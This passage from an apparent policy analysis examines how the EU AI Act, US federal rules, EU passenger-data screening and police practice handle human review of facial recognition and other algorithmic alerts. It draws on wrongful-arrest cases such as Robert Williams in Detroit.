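However, the two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where lawmakers have decided, in EU or national law, that it would be disproportionate. A police force can't grant itself this exemption. A parliament might argue, for instance, that a wanted person would disappear into the crowd before a second officer had checked the match. But police forces and border agencies are among the main users of this technology, and their wrong identifications can do more harm than almost anyone else's. If many countries adopt the exemption, the rule will mostly bind private companies and other public bodies.

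### What the authority itself must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an authority that deploys an AI system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep logs, report incidents, and suspend use if there is reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

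The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires deployers to give reviewers could well include enough time. If a provider's instructions said that reviewers needed at least 30 seconds for each face match, an authority that gave them only five seconds would have trouble showing that it had followed the instructions. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An authority facing a backlog could argue that this lets it decide how many reviewers to employ, and therefore how quickly each one has to work.

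When police use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material, such as footage from a shop robbery, they also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. They often need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, which they must request no later than 48 hours after using the system. They don't need it to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

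### Live identification and predictions of crime

Article 5 of the Act prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes. Even when an exception applies, no decision with an adverse legal effect may be "based solely on the output" of the system, as quoted by Prighter, a compliance company.

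The Article 5 rule covers fewer situations than the two-person rule. It applies to decisions with an adverse legal effect, which include an arrest but may not include a short conversation on the street. The two-person rule covers "any action", so without an exemption, officers would need two confirmations before acting on a match. Article 5 also does not specify what police need besides the system's output. An officer's own comparison of the two faces might be enough, or the police might need separate evidence, such as an identity document.

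Another ban, in Article 5(1)(d), covers software that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that the ban doesn't apply to tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, the Commission's guidelines classify crime prediction systems outside the ban as high-risk.

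For example, a police force could not use software that predicted who would commit burglary only from people's ages, addresses and debts. Detectives could use software to help them assess a man's involvement if they had already found his fingerprints on a broken window, because the facts have to come first. A detective's agreement with a score based only on profiling does not bring the score within the exception, because that agreement isn't a fact about any crime. "Solely" describes what the prediction is based on here, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it describes how the decision is made.

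### What applies now

The Article 5 bans that concern enforcement have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The reason given in its recitals is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

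Systems already on the market before that date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold later. A police force could therefore buy facial recognition software in 2029 and use it until August 2030 without meeting these requirements, if the supplier had lawfully sold the same model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design.

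| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No adverse decision based solely on live biometric identification | 2 February 2025 |
| No predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight, and confirmation of biometric matches by two people | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
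| No adverse police decision based solely on biometric identification from recordings | 2 December 2027 |
| The duties due in December 2027, for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The AI Act already forbids an arrest based solely on a live face match, but it will not forbid one based solely on a match from a recording until December 2027. The Law Enforcement Directive fills part of this gap because it restricts solely automated decisions whether the police use live or recorded images.

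The July 2026 regulation also weakened Article 4, which covers training for anyone who works with AI. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement to use trained reviewers for high-risk systems remains, but does not apply yet.

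Authorities have limited official guidance to help them prepare. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on compliance are to follow (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The regulation requires guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already produced a guideline on Article 14.

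A European technical standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help suppliers more than the police managers who decide how many alerts each officer must check.

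### The American federal rules

The main US federal rules for agencies' own use of AI came in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applied to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This definition is close to the SCHUFA test because a system can qualify even if an official makes the final decision.

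The memorandum required agencies to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, agencies also had to give people harmed by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, 20 months before the corresponding European duties take effect.

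However, the American rules are easier to change and to avoid. The memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, so the White House can replace it without Congress. It does not bind state or city police, who make most American arrests. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after determining in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede the agency's critical work. The AI Act gives police chiefs no comparable general power, although national parliaments can exempt police from its two-person rule for biometric identification.

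### Whether the AI Act makes review real

People who defend the Act's approach argue that good review has to begin with the design of the software. A reviewer can't reject a match without a button for rejecting it, or interpret a score that the supplier refuses to explain. Police forces rarely have the technical knowledge to fix these problems themselves. The Act places duties on the supplier before the sale and then requires the agency using the software to choose trained reviewers with real authority, which deals with several of the failures that the EDPS found in Poland and Australia.

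Critics say that the Act lists what reviewers should be able to do but doesn't require anyone to prove that they can do it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports practitioners' warnings that oversight doesn't solve every problem and depends on the reviewer's training and authority. Another IAPP article describes organisations that assume an organisational chart is enough to show that they have assigned oversight properly. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person responsible for checking alerts would notice a wrong one.

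*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act already overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the July amendments merely bought time. On this view, a duty to test every reviewer would add to the burden on authorities that are already struggling to prepare.

The critics are right that the text of Articles 14 and 26 does not expressly require evidence that human oversight works. Suppliers must document their oversight measures, and before using a high-risk system, many public authorities must describe how they will carry those measures out. But these documents describe how oversight is arranged rather than how well it works, and suppliers of most systems on the Annex III list assess their own compliance. Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and it is hard to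 see how a supplier could show this without watching people try. A regulator or court could read the word as requiring such tests. Even then, a test in the supplier's laboratory would reveal little about how well a tired officer with a long queue of alerts would oversee the system.

An authority that lacks evidence of whether its human review works could collect it with little effort by planting wrong alerts. Suppose a police force planted 200 over a year and removed each one before anyone acted on it. If its officers rejected 190, the force would have good evidence that the review worked. If they rejected only 60, it would know that the review needed to improve. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires an authority to find out whether its review works.

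## Keeping surveillance separate from enforcement

Planted alerts can show whether reviewers notice errors, but they don't change what a reviewer stands to gain from confirming an alert, which may depend on whom the reviewer works for. Some systems therefore use separation of functions, in which one group runs surveillance and checks alerts and another takes enforcement action. For example, an analyst in an office decides whether a passenger is the person on a wanted list, and a border officer at the airport decides whether to stop that passenger. The analyst can't arrest anyone, and the officer never hears about the alerts the analyst rejected.

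This separation is different from purpose limitation, the data protection principle that restricts what an organisation may reuse data for. If airline bookings were collected to catch terrorists, purpose limitation would stop a police force from searching them for people with unpaid parking fines. But a force can obey it and still let one officer run the search, check the result and make the arrest. Two agencies can also divide those tasks and still use the data for a purpose the law forbids.

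A second reviewer in the same unit does not separate surveillance from enforcement, because both reviewers answer to the same manager and work towards the same targets. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification allows both reviewers to come from the same unit. Queensland's revenue office checks each camera picture twice, but it also issues the fines.

### Why it might matter who does the checking

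The argument for separation has three premises:

1. People who act on alerts have reasons to want them confirmed.
2. A reviewer who doesn't act on alerts lacks those reasons.
3. Handing an alert from one group to another creates a record and a pause.

The first premise is often true. A team that spends a day beside a camera van wants results, and so does the commander who asked for the van. But street officers, unlike an analyst in an office, also have a reason to want bad alerts rejected, because they waste time on them and have to apologise to the person they stopped.

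The second premise is weaker, because an independent reviewer also worries about the personal consequences of mistakes. Let F be the harm to a reviewer from forwarding a wrong alert, and M the harm from rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who considered nothing else would forward any alert whose chance of being correct was above F / (F + M). If nobody complains about wrong alerts, but missing a terrorist would end the reviewer's career, M is much larger than F. When M is nine times F, such a reviewer forwards every alert with more than a 10% chance of being correct. Moving the reviewer to another agency raises this threshold only if the new employer is stricter about wrong alerts or more forgiving about missed ones.

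The third premise doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even a biased reviewer has to send something to someone, which takes time and can leave a trace. This may make it the strongest of the three, provided someone keeps the record and the alert can't reach the police another way.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) makes a broader argument for the pause. It divides enforcement into three stages: surveillance, which detects a possible offence; analysis, which identifies the offender and determines guilt; and action, which carries out the penalty. A red-light camera system can automate all three by photographing the car, looking up its owner and posting a ticket. The article proposes that an authority that automates one stage should deliberately keep others inefficient, usually by having people carry them out. If cameras detect possible offences,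 a person should review what they flag. If software does the analysis, a person should review its conclusion, and if the penalty is automatic, a person should hear appeals.

Hartzog and colleagues reason that legislators wrote many laws expecting enforcement to be expensive and officers to overlook trivial breaches. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets during a one-hour commute, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day. Enforced that way, the same law would have become intolerable. They accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce biased enforcement, but they think a person is still needed to recognise, for instance, that a driver was speeding to get someone to hospital.

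This is a good argument for a slow step, but not necessarily for a separate agency, since a single police officer with a large pile of photographs would also be slow. The delay also protects people only if it comes before the enforcement action. An authority could send out fines within seconds and take eight months to answer appeals, which would leave the people fined to bear the delay. The article itself warns of systems in which the government's work is automated while people have to respond in their own free time.

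### How the EU screens air passengers

The EU's 2016 passenger name record (PNR) directive requires surveillance to be kept separate from enforcement. PNR data are the details in an airline booking, such as the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Airlines send them to a passenger information unit in each member state. According to a European Commission review (2020), only the unit's staff should have access to all the data, which they receive 24 to 48 hours before departure. Other authorities can't search the database themselves.

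The unit's software compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, and with search patterns. A pattern might pick out passengers who pay cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use. A member of the unit's staff must review each match, called a hit, individually. Only confirmed hits go to the police, customs or another competent authority, which must decide for itself what to do. The ban on solely automated decisions applies to that authority too.

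The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), a government answer to members of parliament, gives German figures for 2024 that show how much happens between the booking and the arrest.

| Stage in Germany, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once | 153.7 million |
| Cases that the software produced | 214,240 |
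| Cases that the unit passed on after review | 89,982 |
| Measures against wanted people whom officers found | 10,426 |
| Arrests, included in the line above | 1,525 |

The software thus produced about one case for every 700 passengers, and the unit's staff rejected 58% of those cases. Nearly all the cases came from databases, and only 6,831 came from search patterns. Much of what the unit passed on concerned objects, such as stolen travel documents, and the government has no analysis of what officers did with those alerts. Most of the measures against people were steps other than arrest, including open checks in 3,908 cases and refusals of entry in 397.

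Reviewers used to reject a much larger share of matches. Across the EU in 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were wrong matches. In Germany, reviewers kept only 1,960 of 111,588 hits in 2019, rejecting about 98%, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). *EU PNR directive* (2022) reports 88% false alarms among about 108,000 people in 2021. These figures may not count exactly the same things, so the fall to 58% is hard to interpret. The matching may have improved, stolen passports may make up more of the total, or reviewers may have become less strict.

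Many of the wrong hits occur because people have similar names and bookings often lack a date of birth. Better data can supply the missing dates, which reviewers can't do however careful they are. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/13* (2025) is meant to ensure that the units receive information from passengers' travel documents along with their bookings.

EDRi sees the error rate as a reason to abandon the system. Its *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* calls five wrong identifications out of six "ample evidence" that the automated analysis is unsuitable for fighting terrorism. But the harm a wrong hit does to a passenger depends on who sees it. If an analyst rejects it two days before the flight, the passenger loses some privacy but nobody stops them at the gate. If every hit went straight to a border officer, the same software would cause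 tens of thousands of pointless stops a year in Germany alone.

### What the Court of Justice required

A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) whether the EU directive behind the law was valid. The EU court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it strictly. It held that, because the software makes so many mistakes, the suitability of the system "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows.

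The judgment therefore describes that check in more detail than most laws do. Member states must give the unit's staff clear rules and objective criteria for reviewing hits, so that different analysts treat similar hits alike. The unit must not pass on a hit if its analysts find nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if the result appears discriminatory. It must keep records of both the automated search and the review, and it needs enough staff and equipment to meet these requirements.

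The police or border authority must take the unit's review into account and prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's where they conflict. It must also make sure itself that both the automated search and the review were lawful, so an officer who receives a confirmed hit can't just assume that the analyst got it right.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the search criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It also reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the analyst has no basis for checking the result and the passenger has none for contesting it in court. The same reasoning would apply to an opaque fraud score, although the court was interpreting only the passenger data directive.

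Under separate passages on purpose limitation, authorities may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime, and may not keep it in a single database that also serves other purposes. The court considered the Belgian law likely to breach the directive because its aims included monitoring by the intelligence services, a problem that even a perfect review of every hit would not have fixed.

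### How independent the passenger unit is

The Court of Justice allowed the units to review hits, but not to authorise access to older data. After six months, the unit has to mask the details that identify a passenger. Belgium had let its unit approve requests to unmask them. The court held that approval has to come from a judge or a similarly independent body that is neutral towards the parties and not involved in the investigation. The unit didn't qualify, because the directive makes it an authority responsible for fighting crime and allows police and other agencies to lend it staff.

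The passenger unit is thus separate from the officers who make arrests, but not independent of them. In Germany it is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office. The European Commission found that most member states had seconded staff from the police and other authorities, and it reported closer relations as a benefit. An experienced detective probably judges a hit better than a newcomer, but a detective who expects to return to the same squad in two years may not want to be known there for rejecting its leads.

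The agencies that act on the alerts also influence them before the review begins, because they request nearly all the search patterns that produce them. According to the Bundestag document, Germany was using 83 patterns in October 2025, of which 53 came from the Federal Police, 27 from customs and only three from the Federal Criminal Police Office. This is sensible in one way, since customs officers know how smugglers travel, but it means that the unit often checks whether a passenger fits a description that the recipient of the alert asked for.

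Separation can also keep reviewers from learning about their own mistakes. According to the European Commission, authorities in several countries told the units little about what happened with the hits they had passed on, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. An officer who stops the wrong passenger finds out within minutes, but the analyst who confirmed the hit may never know and could keep confirming the same kind of mistaken hit for years.

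The German unit does at least appear to have time to review cases. It had 93 staff in October 2025. If all of them had only reviewed the cases from 2024, each would have handled about ten per working day. Some surely do other work, so the reviewers' real load is higher, but it is still far below 1,000 pictures an hour.

### Other ways to divide the work

France restricted what its software could do but largely did not regulate how staff were organised. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed police forces and transport operators to run software on camera images at large events. The software looked for things such as abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges and people entering closed areas, and could only alert staff to a scene. The law prohibited facial recognition, and an alert alone could not justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual.

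The French approach suits alerts that an operator can check by looking at the screen, such as smoke from a fire, without confirmation from an independent agency. An evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way, but poor at detecting abandoned objects. The legal basis for the trial expired in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April because it had little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then included a new trial, to last until the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

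In gunshot detection, a company does the human review. The best-known American system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to pick up loud bangs. Software locates each bang by comparing when it reached each microphone, and classifies it as a gunshot or something else. Employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listen to the recording and either reject it or alert the police, usually within about a minute. Officers who receive an alert go to the scene without having checked the sound themselves.

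These reviewers don't make arrests, so the first worry about police reviewers doesn't apply to them. However, their employer sells the system. If the company misses a shooting, the victim or a neighbour may call the police and expose the failure. If it sends officers to a firework, they find an empty street, as they might after a real shot. In the terms used earlier, M is large and F is small, so the company has a reason to pass on doubtful sounds.

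Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that about 9% of some 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts had led police to evidence of a gun crime. Some of the other alerts may also have been real gunshots, because people who fire guns tend to leave before police arrive. The vendor's reviewers therefore can't easily learn from the results, and a city can't easily tell whether the reviewers are too lenient.

In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police separated surveillance from enforcement within one force. During a six-month trial, it fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts in the town centre. Staff switched on and monitored the cameras remotely, while officers in the street made the stops and arrests, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). The force reported one false alert among almost half a million faces, but had not published its full evaluation by June 2026.

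Distance alone adds little protection in an arrangement like this. If the remote staff can withhold an alert, someone who isn't standing beside the suspect can check it first. If they only keep the cameras running while the alert goes to the officer on the street, the officer who makes the stop is still the only reviewer. In both cases, everyone involved works for the same chief. Reviewers also have much less time than in passenger screening, since a person walking through a town centre may turn a corner in 20 seconds.

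In Ensenada, a small Argentine city, municipal employees rather than police officers watched the city's 200 cameras when Martín Urtasun did fieldwork in the control room between 2017 and 2019. He describes the room in a chapter of *States of Surveillance*, edited by Avis, Marciniak and Sapignoli. A supervisor kept a log of incidents, and one police officer in the room passed information to the force. The city had not adopted automated facial recognition, so the employees decided what was worth watching. They were badly paid, and the system recorded every camera movement, which let managers see how active each of them had been. An employee could therefore feel pressure to find something suspicious, even while working outside the police.

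### Alerts that bypass the reviewer

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance required police officers who wanted to identify a face to send the image to trained examiners at a state facility for a separate check. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that live facial recognition alerts from cameras run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit group, had nonetheless been going directly to officers' phones. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April while the department examined whether they complied with the ordinance.

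A charity ran the cameras in New Orleans and the police made the arrests, so surveillance and enforcement were formally separate. The ordinance required officers to have examiners check the matches, but the examiners didn't receive the alerts, and a phone app made it easy for officers to skip the check. European passenger units have a stronger safeguard, because the police can't see a unit's raw hits and so can't act on one that nobody has reviewed.

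On 20 October 2025, software monitoring cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a gun. The school system's security staff reviewed the image and correctly cancelled the alert. The principal, unaware of this, reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called for support. Armed officers arrived and handcuffed the boy.

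The check prevented nothing because the alert and its cancellation didn't reach the same people at the same time. A school could avoid this by telling nobody outside the review team until a reviewer has confirmed the gun. But if the gun is real, even a minute's delay could lead to deaths, which is a serious argument for warning the principal immediately. If the school does that, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and someone has to make sure they have seen it. The police dispatcher should also be able to ask the review team whether the alert still stands before sending armed officers.

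### When the handover hides the algorithm

The most serious objection to separation is that it can hide the software's role from the person it affects. The Associated Press revealed in 2025 that the US Border Patrol collects records from automatic number plate readers and uses an algorithm to look for suspicious travel patterns. Agents have passed the resulting alerts to local police, who then stopped the driver for a minor offence such as speeding or failing to signal. A driver stopped this way may never learn that an algorithm had flagged the car.

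American law makes this easy. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer had good reason to believe the driver had committed a traffic offence, whatever the officer's real motive. The prosecution can therefore defend the stop without mentioning the alert. If nobody mentions it, the defence can't ask how often the algorithm is wrong, and the judge can't consider whether driving an unusual route is suspicious.

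*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes several stops prompted by software in which the real reason emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. Hiding the real reason in this way is known as parallel construction, in which investigators build a second, presentable explanation for something they learned another way. Most drivers whom the police search and release have no court case in which the real reason could emerge.

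An officer may also be unable to explain the alert even when asked. Laperruque describes an American deportation officer's testimony about a raid based on a lead from ELITE, a tool that maps possible targets and scores how likely they are to be at an address. The officer said he did not know what data or evidence the system's recommendations were based on. If one person had run the search and made the arrest, a lawyer could at least have questioned that person about both, but when the work is divided, each witness can truthfully say they don't know about the other part.

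Defenders of separation can reply that dividing the work isn't what hides the algorithm, because an officer who did everything alone could also write "speeding" in the report and leave out the alert. And a tip from the Border Patrol to a local force adds no review unless someone without a stake in the stop first checks the alert and can reject it, so an unchecked tip isn't the kind of handover they defend.

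A handover also produces the document a court would need, which could record what the software flagged, who reviewed the flag, what that person looked at and why they confirmed it. If the law required this record to go to the prosecutor and the defence with the case, separating the two roles would make the algorithm easier to examine than when one officer does both jobs and relies on memory.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took this approach to passenger data. The person affected must be able to understand how the search patterns and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities needn't reveal the patterns themselves at that stage. If the decision is challenged, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the patterns and how the software works, and so must the person, except where state security is under threat.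 Because a judge can see the patterns even when a suspect can't, this approach answers the usual objection that disclosure would teach smugglers how to avoid detection.

These replies answer the objection only if separation comes with a duty to disclose. Without that duty, a defendant may be better off facing one officer who knows all the facts. Even the European rules leave a gap, because passengers can't challenge a decision they don't know about. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, says only that the court "seems to introduce" a duty to notify people.

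Some measures also work only if the person does not know about them. In Germany, 2,363 of the measures that followed passenger alerts in 2024 were police observation or covert checks. Until someone tells those passengers, any challenge has to come from the unit's data protection officer or the national supervisory authority, both of which can inspect the search patterns and databases behind a hit.

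## When a facial recognition match justifies police action

Whichever agency checks a face match, someone has to decide whether it justifies a stop or an arrest. A match means only that software has found two faces similar. Before charging someone with burglary, the police have to establish that both images show the same person and that this person committed the burglary. A reviewer who compares the images can help only with the first of these. If a shop camera films a man at the counter ten minutes before a theft, even a correct match doesn't show that he was the thief.

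Police can also misidentify someone after several people have looked at the pictures and agreed on a match. If they all judged the same resemblance, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why another look at the face isn't corroboration

Corroboration is evidence that supports or contradicts the system's output and comes from a source independent of the system. A second opinion about the same face doesn't qualify, because the search returns faces that resemble the one in the image, whether or not they belong to the same person.

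A search of a large face database tends to find someone who looks like the person in the picture, even if that person isn't in the database. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Suppose the software lists one in every million strangers' photographs as a possible match. An average search would then list about 16 strangers. If the culprit is in the database half the time and the software never misses them, the lists would contain about 33 strangers for every culprit, so only about 3% of the candidates would be the right person. Good software does better than this by ranking the culprit near the top, but a larger database still produces more lookalikes for each culprit.

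A reviewer can reject some of the wrong people that a facial recognition search returns. However, the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different from the person police are looking for, so the people left are the ones most likely to fool a human too. In controlled experiments, people often misjudge whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person.

Witnesses have the same difficulty. Let p be the chance, before a photo lineup, that the suspect is guilty. Let h be the chance that the witness picks the suspect if the suspect is guilty, and m the chance if the suspect is innocent. After the witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt is ph / [ph + (1 − p)m].

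Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before a witness tries to identify the culprit, and the witness has a 70% chance of picking the suspect if the suspect is guilty. If detectives found the suspect through, say, a number plate, an innocent suspect will probably look nothing like the culprit, and the witness might have a 10% chance of picking them. The witness's choice then raises the chance of guilt to 88%. If software found the suspect by searching for the culprit's face, an innocent suspect will look a lot like the culprit, and the witness might have a 60% chance of picking them. The same choice, made with the same confidence, then raises the chance of guilt only to 54%.

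Evidence corroborates a match if police would probably not have found it had the match been wrong. Examples include stolen goods in the suspect's flat and phone records that place the suspect at the scene. Living in the city where the crime took place counts for very little.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, in front of his wife and two young daughters on the family's front lawn. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him in a lawsuit, later established how police had identified him as a suspect.

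An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran the search using a still from the shop's security video. The software returned 243 candidates, and an old driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth. The examiner judged it the best match, so the human check contributed to the error by choosing an innocent man over eight people the software had ranked higher. The examiner's report warned that the result was only a lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

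A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security consultant for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had only watched the video of the theft, so she was repeating the examiner's comparison. A prosecutor and a magistrate let the case go ahead without noticing that the only identification came from someone who had never seen the thief in person. No detective had checked where Williams was when the watches disappeared.

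A visual comparison that took seconds finally exposed the error. After Williams had spent a night in a cell, detectives showed him the still image, and he held it up beside his face. One of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. But the police didn't release him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

### A real witness and the wrong man

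A 2025 arrest in New York, which the New York Times reported that August, shows that the problem with the Detroit lineup can occur even when the witness is genuine.

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her. Police used facial recognition software to compare a grainy security camera still with their photographs, and it returned six possible matches, all black men with dreadlocks. They chose Trevis Williams, whose picture they had from an earlier arrest. As in Detroit, the search report included a warning that the match was not probable cause. A detective put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and the woman picked it out.

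Officers arrested him in April. He was 6 feet 2 inches tall and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the offence. The police held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

Unlike the consultant in Detroit, the woman had seen the culprit, but the lineup included a man whom software had selected because he resembled the culprit. Her description was better evidence than the lineup because she gave it before the facial recognition search. It did not match Trevis Williams. The examiner may not have had the description, but the detective had it or could have looked it up, and the arresting officers could see how tall Williams was.

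The New York police said they never make an arrest solely on the basis of facial recognition. They could say so in this case because they also had the lineup. A rule against relying "solely" on a match, like Washington State's, may do little good if a lineup built around the match counts as separate evidence.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 American police departments had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

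### What Detroit agreed to change

Robert Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a lineup because of a facial recognition lead alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
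- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of mistakes with people of colour.
- The department must review cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors if it finds an arrest without independent evidence.

The restriction on lineups is the most valuable of these because it requires detectives to look for other evidence before a witness sees the photograph. It would have prevented the New York lineup unless detectives had found other evidence against Trevis Williams. It might also have prevented a second well-known mistake in Detroit, where police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023 after a face match and a lineup in which the victim picked her out. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

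Under this rule, detectives who have only a blurry video and a match have to leave the case unsolved, even if the match is right. Someone also has to judge what counts as "independent and reliable" evidence. A detective might be tempted to say it is enough that the suspect once shopped at the same store.

### How British police search stored images

All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition, the British police term for a search of stored images, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. An investigator starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera, dashcam or witness's phone. The software compares it with the police database and lists the most similar faces. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), an operator then verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officer, who is supposed to consider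 it alongside the other evidence and make further enquiries.

The police treat a facial recognition match as intelligence, which helps them decide where to look, and not as evidence, which they can use to prove a case. A match might lead them to a man's name and address, and they could then find out whether his bank card was used near the crime. If it was, they have some evidence, but if he was at work 200 miles away, they should drop him as a suspect.

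The operator judges whether the faces are similar enough to be worth pursuing. The investigating officer then has to find out whether the candidate is the culprit, and can't do that by looking at the two pictures again. If the officer treats the operator's verification as proof, nobody investigates whether the candidate committed the crime.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The inspectorate recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation that has a usable image. This makes sense for the victims of unsolved crimes, but detectives in these cases have already run out of other leads, so they are less likely to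 have other evidence to support a match.

### What the inspectors found

HMICFRS reported on retrospective searches in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 of them in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The percentage doesn't show how many possible matches were the right person, and a search that returns no match may be more accurate than one that returns the wrong person.

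Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to an inspection report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some didn't always do enough to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate investigative action.

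The inspectors also found users who uploaded blurred images or images containing several faces. A reviewer can't make up for a bad probe image by studying it longer, because a blurred face resembles many people. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so a search might return one of those as a candidate.

CaraComp notes that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a defence lawyer may not find out that a search produced the suspect's name, and so may not realise that a witness who later picked the suspect was looking at a lookalike. The force also can't count its mistakes. If officers wrongly arrested someone after one in every 1,000 searches that returned a candidate, that would be over 200 people a year, and they could easily go uncounted if the logs were incomplete.

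A written procedure with an operator and an investigating officer has not ensured that both do their jobs. The inspectors referred to "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", which doesn't suggest that most officers behave this way.

### What the data protection audits found

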